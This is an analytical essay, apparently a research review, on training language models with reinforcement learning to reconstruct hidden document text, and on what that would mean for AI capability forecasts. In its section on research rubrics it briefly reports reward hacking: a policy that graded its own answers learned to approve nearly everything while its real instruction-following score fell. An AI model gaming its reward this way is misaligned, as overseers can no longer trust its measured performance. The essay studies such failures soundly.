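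Lyu did not test RLP, so the 82% may not apply to it. RLP instructs the policy to write the next few steps instead of jumping to a boxed answer, and training updates only the tokens of the thought, so any change in how the model states its answers is a side effect. But RLP's main model was small, and small pretrained models have a related problem with ending their outputs. Lyu had to leave out Qwen2.5-1.5B because almost all its outputs ran to the token limit before training. A model that learns to stop in time can score many points higher without gaining knowledge.

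### A stricter baseline

In an essay on RL results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the model it started from when that model is given a few worked examples in the prompt. These examples show the model how to answer and require no training. If they produce the same gain, RL has mainly taught the model what the examples show.

By this standard, RLP's gains on the smallest Qwen model disappear. RLP raised its MMLU-Pro score from 28.17 to 34.62 and its GPQA score from 25.25 to 28.28. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same model 36.76 and 28.28 without RLP, using five worked examples. The result is different for Qwen3-14B-Base, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained with RLP on a billion tokens:

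| Test | Before RLP | After RLP | Developer's score without RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.56 | 80.59 | 81.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.20 | 65.53 | 61.03 |
| GPQA | 44.44 | 48.15 | 39.90 |
| GSM8K | 90.36 | 94.04 | 92.49 |

RLP improved the four scores by 4.4 points on average. The average gain over the better of the two scores without RLP is 2.3 points, with a small loss on MMLU. The prompts differ, so these comparisons are rough. But at this size, RLP seems to have done more than repair the model's answers. Three of the four tests cover fields other than school mathematics. The experiment stopped before post-training, which has shrunk RLP's lead in other models.

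A higher score across many subjects can also come from practice with the exam's format. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* describes an experiment on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, in which the developers replaced 5% of the last 100 billion training tokens with practice questions in logic, reading comprehension and algebra. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, rose from 44.24 to 56.36, while its score on MMLU, which offers four, barely changed. The practice evidently helped the model choose among many plausible options without changing its general knowledge much.

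### When random rewards also help

The random-reward result mentioned earlier comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of mathematics questions and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers by the untrained model | 27.1 |
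| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any text inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss gave no information about which answers were right, yet it brought almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of this to a behavior the model already had before the training. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and predicted the output instead. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers in plain language. Training with any of the rewards made code more frequent at first, and random rewards eventually raised its frequency to 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct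 by 21.6 points.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so the limit never blocks a rise. It does block a fall below 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off only some of the downward pushes, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

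Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe two alternatives, one of which is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining and training helped it recall them. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues found something similar with AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

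The other possibility is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, since the limit has too small an effect to teach them anything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the effect of random rewards is not unique to Qwen. It describes training OLMo-2, an open model, with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A prompt can thus draw out abilities that random updates then reinforce.

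### Which reconstruction results are exposed

Part of the gain in both Webscale-RL and RPT could come from habits that almost any reward would have strengthened. This concern is strongest for Webscale-RL, whose policy was Qwen2.5-3B, from the family that Shao and colleagues studied, and whose largest lead was on MATH500. RPT's policy also came from a Qwen model, and its training text was competition mathematics.

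Golden Goose also used a Qwen model, but one of its runs serves as a control. When Lu and colleagues continued RL on the old tasks with correct rewards, the model got slightly worse at mathematics and science, so the new tasks must have contributed something beyond the extra training.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is less likely to apply to RLP than its use of Qwen suggests. RLP's published algorithm makes a single update for each batch of thoughts, so the policy has not moved away from its earlier version and GRPO's limit on that movement never takes effect. Shao and colleagues used the same arrangement as one way of turning the limit off. If the code follows the algorithm, the limit can't account for RLP's gains. RLP could still be selecting habits that Qwen learned in pretraining, but only through the reward.

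The results on other model families are more convincing, including RLPT's gain with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues also trained that model, and spurious rewards nearly always failed to help it or the other models outside the Qwen family. Their findings on Qwen don't cover RLP's results on Nemotron either. However, Nemotron is not completely independent of Qwen. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* explains that the model's pretraining data included questions and solutions written by Qwen3 models, so it could have learned some of Qwen's behavior from them.

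These doubts apply to most RL research on Qwen models, not just to reconstruction, and a simple control would resolve much of the uncertainty. A developer could repeat the training with the same documents and rollouts but shuffle the scores within each group. Any remaining gain would have come from the updates and prompts, since the scores would no longer depend on agreement with the hidden text.

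### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Only a few experiments have trained models on documents and tested them on open-ended work. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata hid the next chapter of a novel. The policy read condensed information about the story so far, reasoned about it, and wrote a detailed plan for the hidden chapter. A story-writing model then turned the plan into prose.

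The reward did not require the plan to match the real chapter. It measured how much the plan helped a model to predict that chapter. If $x$ is the information about the story, $c$ the plan and $y$ the real chapter, the improvement is

$$I(c) = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, c)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where PPL is perplexity. A plan that lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7 has an improvement of 2.5%.

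This kind of reward is more useful for a whole chapter than for the memoir's missing sentence. A plan that correctly anticipates which characters meet and what they quarrel about makes thousands of words slightly more likely, even if most of the details are wrong.

Human readers compared pairs of chapters, one written from the trained policy's plan and the other from an untrained model or one trained by supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the trained policy's chapters on almost every quality they judged, by a wider margin in science fiction and fantasy. No checker marked the work at any stage, so this is direct evidence that a reward based on existing text can improve open-ended writing.

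The result is weaker as evidence of transfer, because the policy practiced planning chapters and the readers judged chapters written from its plans. The strong conclusion needs open-ended transfer, meaning that practice on documents also improves work the policy has not practiced, such as a letter of advice. A preference for one chapter also doesn't show that the policy can sustain a plot through a whole book.

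### Planning research

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, December 2025) applied a related idea to science. A language model extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of a set of research papers. The rubric listed features that a good plan for that goal should have. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the original policy then graded the plan against the rubric.

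A plan can earn full marks without matching the paper's method if it meets the rubric's criteria, so this is not strictly a reconstruction task. This avoids much of the trouble with valid alternatives, but the rubric now has to specify what makes a plan good. If it omits an important feature, the policy gets no reward for including that feature.

Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. Goel and colleagues also trained and tested models on medical papers and recent preprints, using a panel of leading language models to grade the plans. Scores rose by 12% to 22% relative to the original model, and training in one field improved plans in others.

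The transfer between fields goes further than the novel experiment, although all the tasks were still research plans and language models judged this part. The human experts' judgments are stronger evidence, but they cover one field, and the experts did not carry out the plans, which could look thorough and still fail in the laboratory. The comparison was also with the original model, so it does not show whether another form of training would have achieved as much with the same compute.

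Keeping the marker frozen was probably important. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow detailed instructions, using checklists that resemble the research rubrics. With a learned judge, the method raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by up to 11.1 points. When the policy marked its own answers and its judgments changed as it trained, it learned to approve almost everything. The measured reward rose while IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. A frozen marker can't become more lenient, but a policy can still learn to write plans that exploit the marker's existing weaknesses.

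### Recovering an argument and making one

The reason to expect transfer is that a policy can't reliably recover an argument's conclusion unless it can make the argument. This was true of the sliding block's stopping distance, and it is also true of a court judgment with its ruling removed or a medical case report without the diagnosis. A policy can't tell from legal style which party should win, so to predict the ruling correctly in thousands of cases, it must learn to weigh facts against rules, the same skill a lawyer uses when giving advice.

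Pretraining gives this argument some support. Like reconstruction, it trains a model only to predict what authors wrote, yet pretrained models can translate, summarize and solve problems that nobody set them in training. The objection that reconstruction is mere imitation is too broad, because it also implies that pretraining should have failed.

An author has already done part of the work in the text before the gap. A case report mentions the symptoms that turned out to matter and arranges them so that the diagnosis follows, whereas a doctor advising a patient must first decide which of many facts are relevant. Predicting the diagnosis from the report trains the inference but not this selection. The research-plan experiment avoids some of this problem by giving the policy only a goal.

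The reward also favors the author's answer over a better one. This makes little difference on an exam, where a competent author and the answer key usually agree, but it can matter a great deal in open-ended work. If a policy proposes a better experiment than the one in a paper, a reconstruction reward scores the improvement as a mistake. Imitation is useful while the authors are better than the policy at the task, as published novelists presumably were in Gurung and Lapata's experiment. Imitation helps less as the policy catches up, so a success with a small model may not repeat with a leading one.

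So the two sides disagree mainly about how much of open-ended work consists of inference that models can learn from documents. Exam results can't settle this, because exams also use facts chosen in advance and give credit for one known answer.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would start every arm from the same pretrained model, give each the same total compute, including rollouts and judge models, and then apply the same full post-training. Four arms would separate the main explanations:

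| Arm | Extra training | What a tie with reconstruction would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | RL on hidden passages from general text | – |
| Continued pretraining | Next-token prediction on the same text and more | Ordinary reading is just as good |
| Shuffled rewards | The same RL, with scores shuffled within each group | Agreement with the text adds nothing |
| RLVR | More mathematics and code tasks with checkers | Existing checkers are enough |

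The text should exclude mathematics and code, since these would let the reconstruction arm gain from material that RLVR already covers. It should also exclude one whole field, such as law. The pretrained model would still know some law, so better legal advice after reconstruction would show that the reasoning carried over from other subjects. The experiment should use at least two model families, only one of them Qwen.

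The post-training should include supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and training on human preferences, because developers already use preferences to improve open-ended answers.

Experts would then judge open-ended work in their own fields, such as legal memos, research plans, letters explaining a diagnosis, and short stories. They would see two answers in random order without knowing which arm produced each. Both answers would have the same length limit, so that a longer one couldn't win merely by looking more thorough. The experts would record factual errors separately from their overall preference.

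The sample would need to be larger than in most studies of this kind. If experts preferred the reconstruction arm 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they preferred it 55% of the time, about 780 would be needed. At one hour per comparison and $150 an hour, 780 comparisons with each of the three other arms would cost about $350,000, not including the cost of training the models. At the prices Barber and Denain report, the same amount would buy between 175 and 1,750 RL tasks.

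If the experts clearly preferred reconstruction to all three alternatives, including in law, that would support the demanding form of the fourth premise. If reconstruction did better on exams but the experts rated it equal to the alternatives, its benefit would be limited to work that checkers can already measure. If it did better everywhere except in law, that would suggest that the policy had learned how people argue in each field, and that developers would need suitable documents for every kind of work they wanted to improve.

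## What a document lacks as an environment

The experts in the proposed experiment would judge finished pieces of work, such as memos and letters. Many jobs don't divide neatly into such pieces, because each action changes the situation for the next one. A programmer runs a program to see how it fails, and a doctor orders a test before choosing a treatment. Reinforcement learning can train a model for such jobs by placing it in an environment, and some researchers now use that word for a collection of documents. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large corpus as a "near-inexhaustible external environment".

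In standard reinforcement learning, an environment responds to actions over many steps. At step $t$ it is in a state $s_t$, the policy takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state and may return a reward:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

The policy's objective is to maximize total reward over the whole sequence, so it may have to spend several steps gathering information that earns no reward until much later.

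A reconstruction task ends after one answer and one score. RL researchers call this kind of one-step problem a contextual bandit. The chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, but they only add to the policy's own context, and nothing outside the policy responds until the grader scores the answer.

### One fault, repaired twice

Suppose a bakery's program adds up the sales between two days of the year, numbered from 1 to 365. The owner complains that the January total leaves out 31 January. The monthly report asks for days 1 to 31, but the function that selects the sales contains this line:

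`if start <= day < end:`

The developer changed the second `<` to `<=`. She also had to change the weekly report, which used the first day of the next week as its end date and would now have counted that day twice. The project's public record contains the complaint, the old code and both changes.

In the reconstruction task, the policy reads the complaint and the old code, then writes a fix. The task ends after the grader compares this fix with the developer's.

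In a live system, the policy can run the January report and see that the total is too low. If it changes the line and runs the program's tests, the weekly test fails. It can then correct the weekly report, as the developer did, or undo its first change and make the monthly report request days 1 to 32. Both repairs work and pass the tests.

The record contains the change to the weekly report but not the failed test that revealed the need for it. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had made a different first change. A policy trained only on the record therefore gets no practice in deciding what to check or responding to the results.

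Recovering from mistakes matters more as jobs get longer. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If it can notice and undo half of its errors, it will finish with no uncorrected error 61% of the time. One commenter on the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a chess example in which ChatGPT writes that a player has captured the queen when this has not happened, and then continues as if it had. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so they offer no examples of how to recover from it.

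In reconstruction, the policy trains on its own chains of thought, so it can learn to correct a mistake in its reasoning before it answers. But it can't learn this way to recover from an action that has changed something outside its reasoning, such as deleting the wrong file.

### SWE-RL and the recorded fix

In February 2025, before most of the reconstruction papers appeared, researchers mainly at Meta trained a model to recover recorded fixes without running any code during training. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, gave their policy a description of a fault and the full text of the relevant files. The reward for its proposed changes was

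$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{similarity to the developer's changes} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A standard Python function measured the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. It finds matching stretches of characters, doubles their total length and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Applied to the bakery's line alone, it gives these scores:

| New line | Effect | Similarity |
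|---|---|---|
| `if start <= day <= end:` | Correct, and identical to the recorded fix | 1.00 |
| `if start < day <= end:` | Wrong, because it leaves out the first day | 0.98 |
| `if start <= day < end + 1:` | Correct | 0.90 |

Both alternatives share 22 characters with the recorded fix, but the correct one scores lower because it is four characters longer than the wrong one. SWE-RL compares whole sets of changes, so its scores would differ from these, but it has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage different solutions that work equally well.

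Partial credit still worked better than rewarding only exact matches. With exact-match rewards alone, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the policy got worse at repairs.

The researchers copied 4.6 million code repositories and collected public activity from 2015 to August 2024 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. This gave them 24 million accepted pull requests (proposed changes with the discussion around them), which they filtered to about 11 million. For RL, they selected only high-quality pull requests linked to a bug report. Training ran for 1,600 steps with 32 problems each, so it used at most 51,200 distinct problems.

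At first, each task included only the files that the developer had changed. This revealed which files to edit, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. The researchers had to add relevant files that needed no change. A programmer in a live system, by contrast, has to find the right files among all the others.

The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. This was the best result then reported for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. However, it depended on running code during the test. The system generated 500 candidate repairs for each problem, ran them against the project's tests and others that the model had written, and submitted the best one. A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and a single attempt:

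| Model | Answers in the correct format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model came from writing edits in a usable format. SWE-RL beat supervised fine-tuning, which taught the format equally well, by 5.2 points, or 26 problems.

The claims about transfer also need care. The abstract of *SWE-RL* reports improvement on five kinds of task outside the training, including the use of software libraries, but the scores on the library tests were the same as the original model's. The score on MATH rose from 63.2 to 73.7 when the grader required a strict answer format, but only from 70.9 to 73.7 when it also accepted boxed answers. The clearest gains were 11.1 and 13.6 points on two tests of predicting what a program does. Supervised fine-tuning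 achieved most of those gains too.

In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues used more of each pull request record, arranging developers' changes and reviewers' comments as alternating turns in a dialogue. They continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on these dialogues, and after further training it solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The dialogues show people acting and then responding to criticism, but the reviewers were commenting on the developers' code, so their comments may be useless once the policy writes something different.

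### Forecasts with answers fixed by events

Old news can be used to write questions with only one correct answer, such as who became prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. This avoids the problem of valid alternatives that arises with a memoir, whose author could have written many different sentences. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned news reports into such questions. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, with short answers such as names or places, and another checked and edited them.

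The researchers generated about 745,000 questions from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183, about one for every five articles. Over 40% of the questions selected from the articles originally contained the answer in their own text. Training on these questions made the model worse at forecasting, so the researchers rewrote or discarded them.

The policy gives its best guess and a probability $q$ that the guess is right. The reward combines accuracy with a version of the Brier score, which encourages honest probabilities:

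$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the guess is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The extra 1 for a correct guess encourages the policy to keep making guesses on hard questions. Suppose its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, and it states 10% confidence. The average reward would be 0.11 with the extra 1 but only 0.01 without it, barely better than the 0 it could get by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Models trained without the extra 1 answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for models trained with it.

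Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, after the release of the model they started from. Their model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Its stated probabilities also became more accurate on questions that were not forecasts, in MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and a test of factual knowledge.

Chance affects the reward, since sound forecasts of 70% should turn out wrong three times in ten, but these random errors mostly just slow learning. Old questions no longer test a new model's foresight once it has learned the outcomes in pretraining, so the supply of useful questions depends on the flow of fresh news. Chandak and colleagues also left out long forecasts because nobody has a clear way to grade them.

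*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes similar training on 100,000 true-or-false questions. The best system combined seven trained models and had an ordinary Brier score of 0.190. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. In simulated bets on a prediction market, the system made $52, a 10% return.

Later work made forecasting a multi-step task. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the policy can search a news archive, open articles and run short programs, but the tools reject any article published after the forecast date. When the policy forecasts the same event again at a later date, it gets back its earlier notes. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent with the same three tools. These archives are environments in a fuller sense than a hidden passage, because each search determines what the policy reads next. However, no search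 can change the event, so the policy practices investigating but never has to deal with the consequences of intervening.

### SPICE and tasks that adapt

In SPICE, a single model trains in two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer. As the Reasoner, it tries to answer the question eight times without seeing the document, and earns 1 for each correct attempt. The Challenger's reward for a valid question is

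$$r_C = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the eight scores. If the Reasoner succeeds four times, $v$ is 0.25 and the Challenger earns the maximum of 1. One success earns it 0.37, while eight successes or eight failures earn only 0.04. The Challenger is thus rewarded for writing effective tasks, and it has to make them harder as the Reasoner improves.

One document gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it generated one about the distance from an invented planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The expected answer was the Earth–Sun distance from the document. That number is correct for the new question only if the Challenger's arithmetic is correct, so the document no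 longer guarantees the answer.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 20,000 documents, and its average score across 11 tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9. In another comparison, the model reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so documents account for about 3 of the 8 points gained. The documents' subject also mattered more than it had for RLP. Mathematical documents alone gave an average of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 on general tests, while general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0.

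The largest reported gain, 11.9 points for OctoThinker-8B, is less certain. On 7 of the 11 tests, SPICE's score matches the best competing score to one decimal place. That many ties would be surprising by chance, so the figures need checking.

SPICE has a Challenger that adapts the difficulty of the questions to the policy. The documents remain fixed, however, and each question still ends after one answer.

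### Whether human authors set a ceiling

If the reward measures agreement with human text, a policy might never become better than the people who wrote it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy earns the most when its answer agrees with what the author wrote.
2. An answer better than the author's disagrees with the text.
3. So the policy can approach the author's ability but can't pass it.

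A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that even a very advanced model that had only learned to predict human games would play chess like a human, and would lose to Stockfish, a program built to win. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that superhuman ability will come mainly from agents' own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit".

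Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it:

1. Authors often record things they did not have to work out, because they observed them or started from the answer.
2. A policy that can't see those things has to infer them from the rest of the text.
3. Better inference therefore continues to earn more, even after the policy has become better at it than the author.
4. So the author's ability is not a ceiling on what the task rewards.

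One of his examples is a list of numbers with their prime factors. To write "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003", an author needs only one multiplication. A policy given 2,021,027 has to find the factors, and if it tries the primes in order, it will succeed at the 169th. Results in scientific papers work similarly. A chemist who expected a yield of 80% but measured 35% will report 35%. To earn the reward, a policy has to predict 35% from the description of the method, which is a better prediction than the chemist made.

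The second premise of the ceiling argument is therefore false for some texts. But a policy won't necessarily learn to do a demanding task. A reply to Yudkowsky describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a trained policy would probably win only a third of the time. Reconstruction has the same problem when no rollout solves the task. To learn factoring, a policy would need to practice on many small numbers before large ones. A policy may therefore be least likely to learn from the texts that could take it furthest beyond their authors.

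The kind of text determines which argument applies:

| Hidden text | How the author arrived at it | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a memoir | Chose it | A better sentence earns nothing, which supports the ceiling |
| A chess move or a software fix | Judged it to be good | The ceiling mostly holds, at about the level of the best authors |
| A measurement or a news event | Observed it | The policy can surpass the author's foresight |
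| The factors of a number | Started from them | The policy can surpass the author if easier examples lead up to it |
| A miscalculation | Made a mistake | Predicting it may be hard, but the reward favors a wrong answer |

Even where authors rely on judgment, many authors together may teach more than any one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games. It sometimes played better than every player in the data when the researchers made it choose its most likely moves more often. Favoring likely moves can filter out mistakes that different players make in different positions, but it is unlikely to produce a strong move that none of them would consider.

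Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about ordinary pretraining. A later review calls the question it raises academic because developers have since added other kinds of training. The question becomes practical again if developers use agreement with human text as a reward.

### What records can supply

Recorded text can supply practice in many of the judgments that make up a long job. A policy can learn to infer a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, find the line of code that caused a reported bug, or estimate how likely an event is. If it has a search tool, it can also practice gathering evidence over many steps, provided the archive contains what it looks for. Project histories add examples of the consequences of actions, but only of actions that somebody took.

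Developers still need purpose-built environments to train a policy on tasks whose results depend on its choices, such as trying a repair that nobody has tried, undoing a mistake, or deciding when to stop testing. These environments range from program-generated puzzles, such as the more than 100 kinds in *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), to working copies of software.

In programming, a stored repository with tests can provide much of the material for an environment, and it becomes one when a developer gets it to run. Wei and colleagues say this is difficult because running code is costly and runnable projects are scarce, but they planned to add this step to their method. Medicine has no equivalent, because a case report describes how one patient responded to one treatment, and a developer can't rerun the case with a different drug.

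## What success or failure would mean for capability forecasts

Reconstruction can't replace working environments, but it could speed up AI progress if a shortage of training tasks would otherwise slow that progress. Forecasters disagree about how likely such a shortage is, and many don't model it at all. The same experimental result could therefore change one forecast considerably without affecting another.

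### What forecasters assume about data

Some forecasters treat compute as the main driver of progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends recent trends to the end of the decade. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and if that continues, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as the leading models did when the report came out. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and good human-written text is becoming scarce. Epoch AI expects developers to fill the gap with images, video and synthetic data (training data that models produce), including the reasoning that models write during RL, so compute would remain the scarcer input. *AI in 2030* forecasts what further scaling should bring but gives no date for general intelligence.

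In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord argues that the period when RL could grow without adding much to total training compute is nearly over. Working mainly from OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that raising a score on the AIME mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute if the finished model reasons for longer, but 10,000 times as much if the extra compute goes into RL training. Early increases in RL added little to the total because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

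Ord allowed for one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute him. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His evidence comes mostly from one company and a few benchmarks. That evidence concerns a shortage of compute, so an endless supply of tasks would not rebut it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) separates three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more data of a kind they already have (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of a skill for which they have none (coverage). In a coverage shortage, for instance, a developer may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how analysts built them. Reconstruction clearly helps with quantity, but it helps with coverage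 only if a policy can work out the missing steps from the finished product, as Li and colleagues hope it can with text.

Forethought concludes that these shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how widely skills learned through RL transfer to other tasks. It doubts that the shortages would stop progress from accelerating afterwards, because AI researchers could develop learning methods that need less data.

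The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) doesn't choose between these views. It presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible. Limited data is one cause of the slowdown in the second scenario, while the third requires data to keep growing without serious limits. The report estimates the stock of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, which puts the data limit much closer.

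A third approach extends measured trends without treating training data as a separate input. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. It combined three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, the revenue of the leading AI company, and the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. The group's full model also accounts for some causes of progress, including growth in compute, human labor and the automation of AI research.

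Surveys give much later dates, partly because they cover a harder milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. These medians combine many private judgments, with no common assumption about training data.

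### Why success may leave a forecast unchanged

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's model makes the role of data easy to see. Let $u_0$ be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, $u_{AC}$ the factor that an automated coder would provide, and $d$ the time in which the speed-up, minus one, doubles. The wait is then

$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are $u_0 = 2$, $u_{AC} = 20$ and $d = 5$ months, which give a wait of about 21 months. The formula has no term for text or tasks, but the trend can continue at this pace only if developers keep finding suitable training data. If reconstruction succeeds, it may help keep $d$ at five months, and the forecast will not change.

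Success shortens a forecast only if the forecaster thought data might run short. Suppose she expects a wait of 21 months without a shortage, and 34 months if scarce data lengthens the doubling time to eight months. If she gives the shortage a 30% chance, her average wait is about 25 months. Becoming certain that reconstruction would prevent the shortage would shorten that average by less than four months. For a larger change, reconstruction would have to make progress faster than the existing trend.

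Other uncertainties matter more, such as the size of the speed-up, $u_0$. Anthropic's staff estimated an average factor of about 4 in an internal survey, while a study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, found 1.04 to 1.2 and probably underestimated the effect. The wait is 13 months if $u_0 = 4$ and 33 months if $u_0 = 1.2$.

The full AI Futures model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would lengthen his timelines "a bit", so he has only a small delay to remove. The other forecasts would react differently:

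| Forecast | Would full success shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Compute trends to 2030 | No, since it already assumes that synthetic data will fill the gap |
| Date of an automated coder | Slightly, for a forecaster who allowed for a data shortage |
| Poor returns on RL compute | Only if reconstruction improved the returns |
| Automation of AI research | Yes, if the missing data would have caused the delay |
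| The four scenarios for 2030 | It would make "progress slows" less likely |
| AGI in every non-physical occupation | Probably the most, because many of these occupations lack checkers |

The last row follows from the definitions. Coding already has tests, so better training in law or medicine would do little to bring an automated coder closer. AGI, as the survey defined it, has to do well in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a method that made it possible to train on work that can't be checked would remove one of the main obstacles.

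### If reconstruction works in general fields

If the strong conclusion is true, reconstruction improves open-ended work in most subjects as the developer scales it up. The supply of text would then limit training less, because a model could learn more from each document than it does in pretraining. The supply of tasks would no longer limit training, except for jobs that need a live environment. Compute would become the limit, because every task requires several long rollouts.

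Free tasks would remove only part of the expense of training, because developers would still have to pay for compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL tasks, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. Buying the task adds $200 to $2,000, for a total of $2,600 to $4,400. If tasks were free and used the same compute, the same budget would cover between 8% and 83% more of them. The benefit would be greater in fields where good tasks are hard to obtain at any price.

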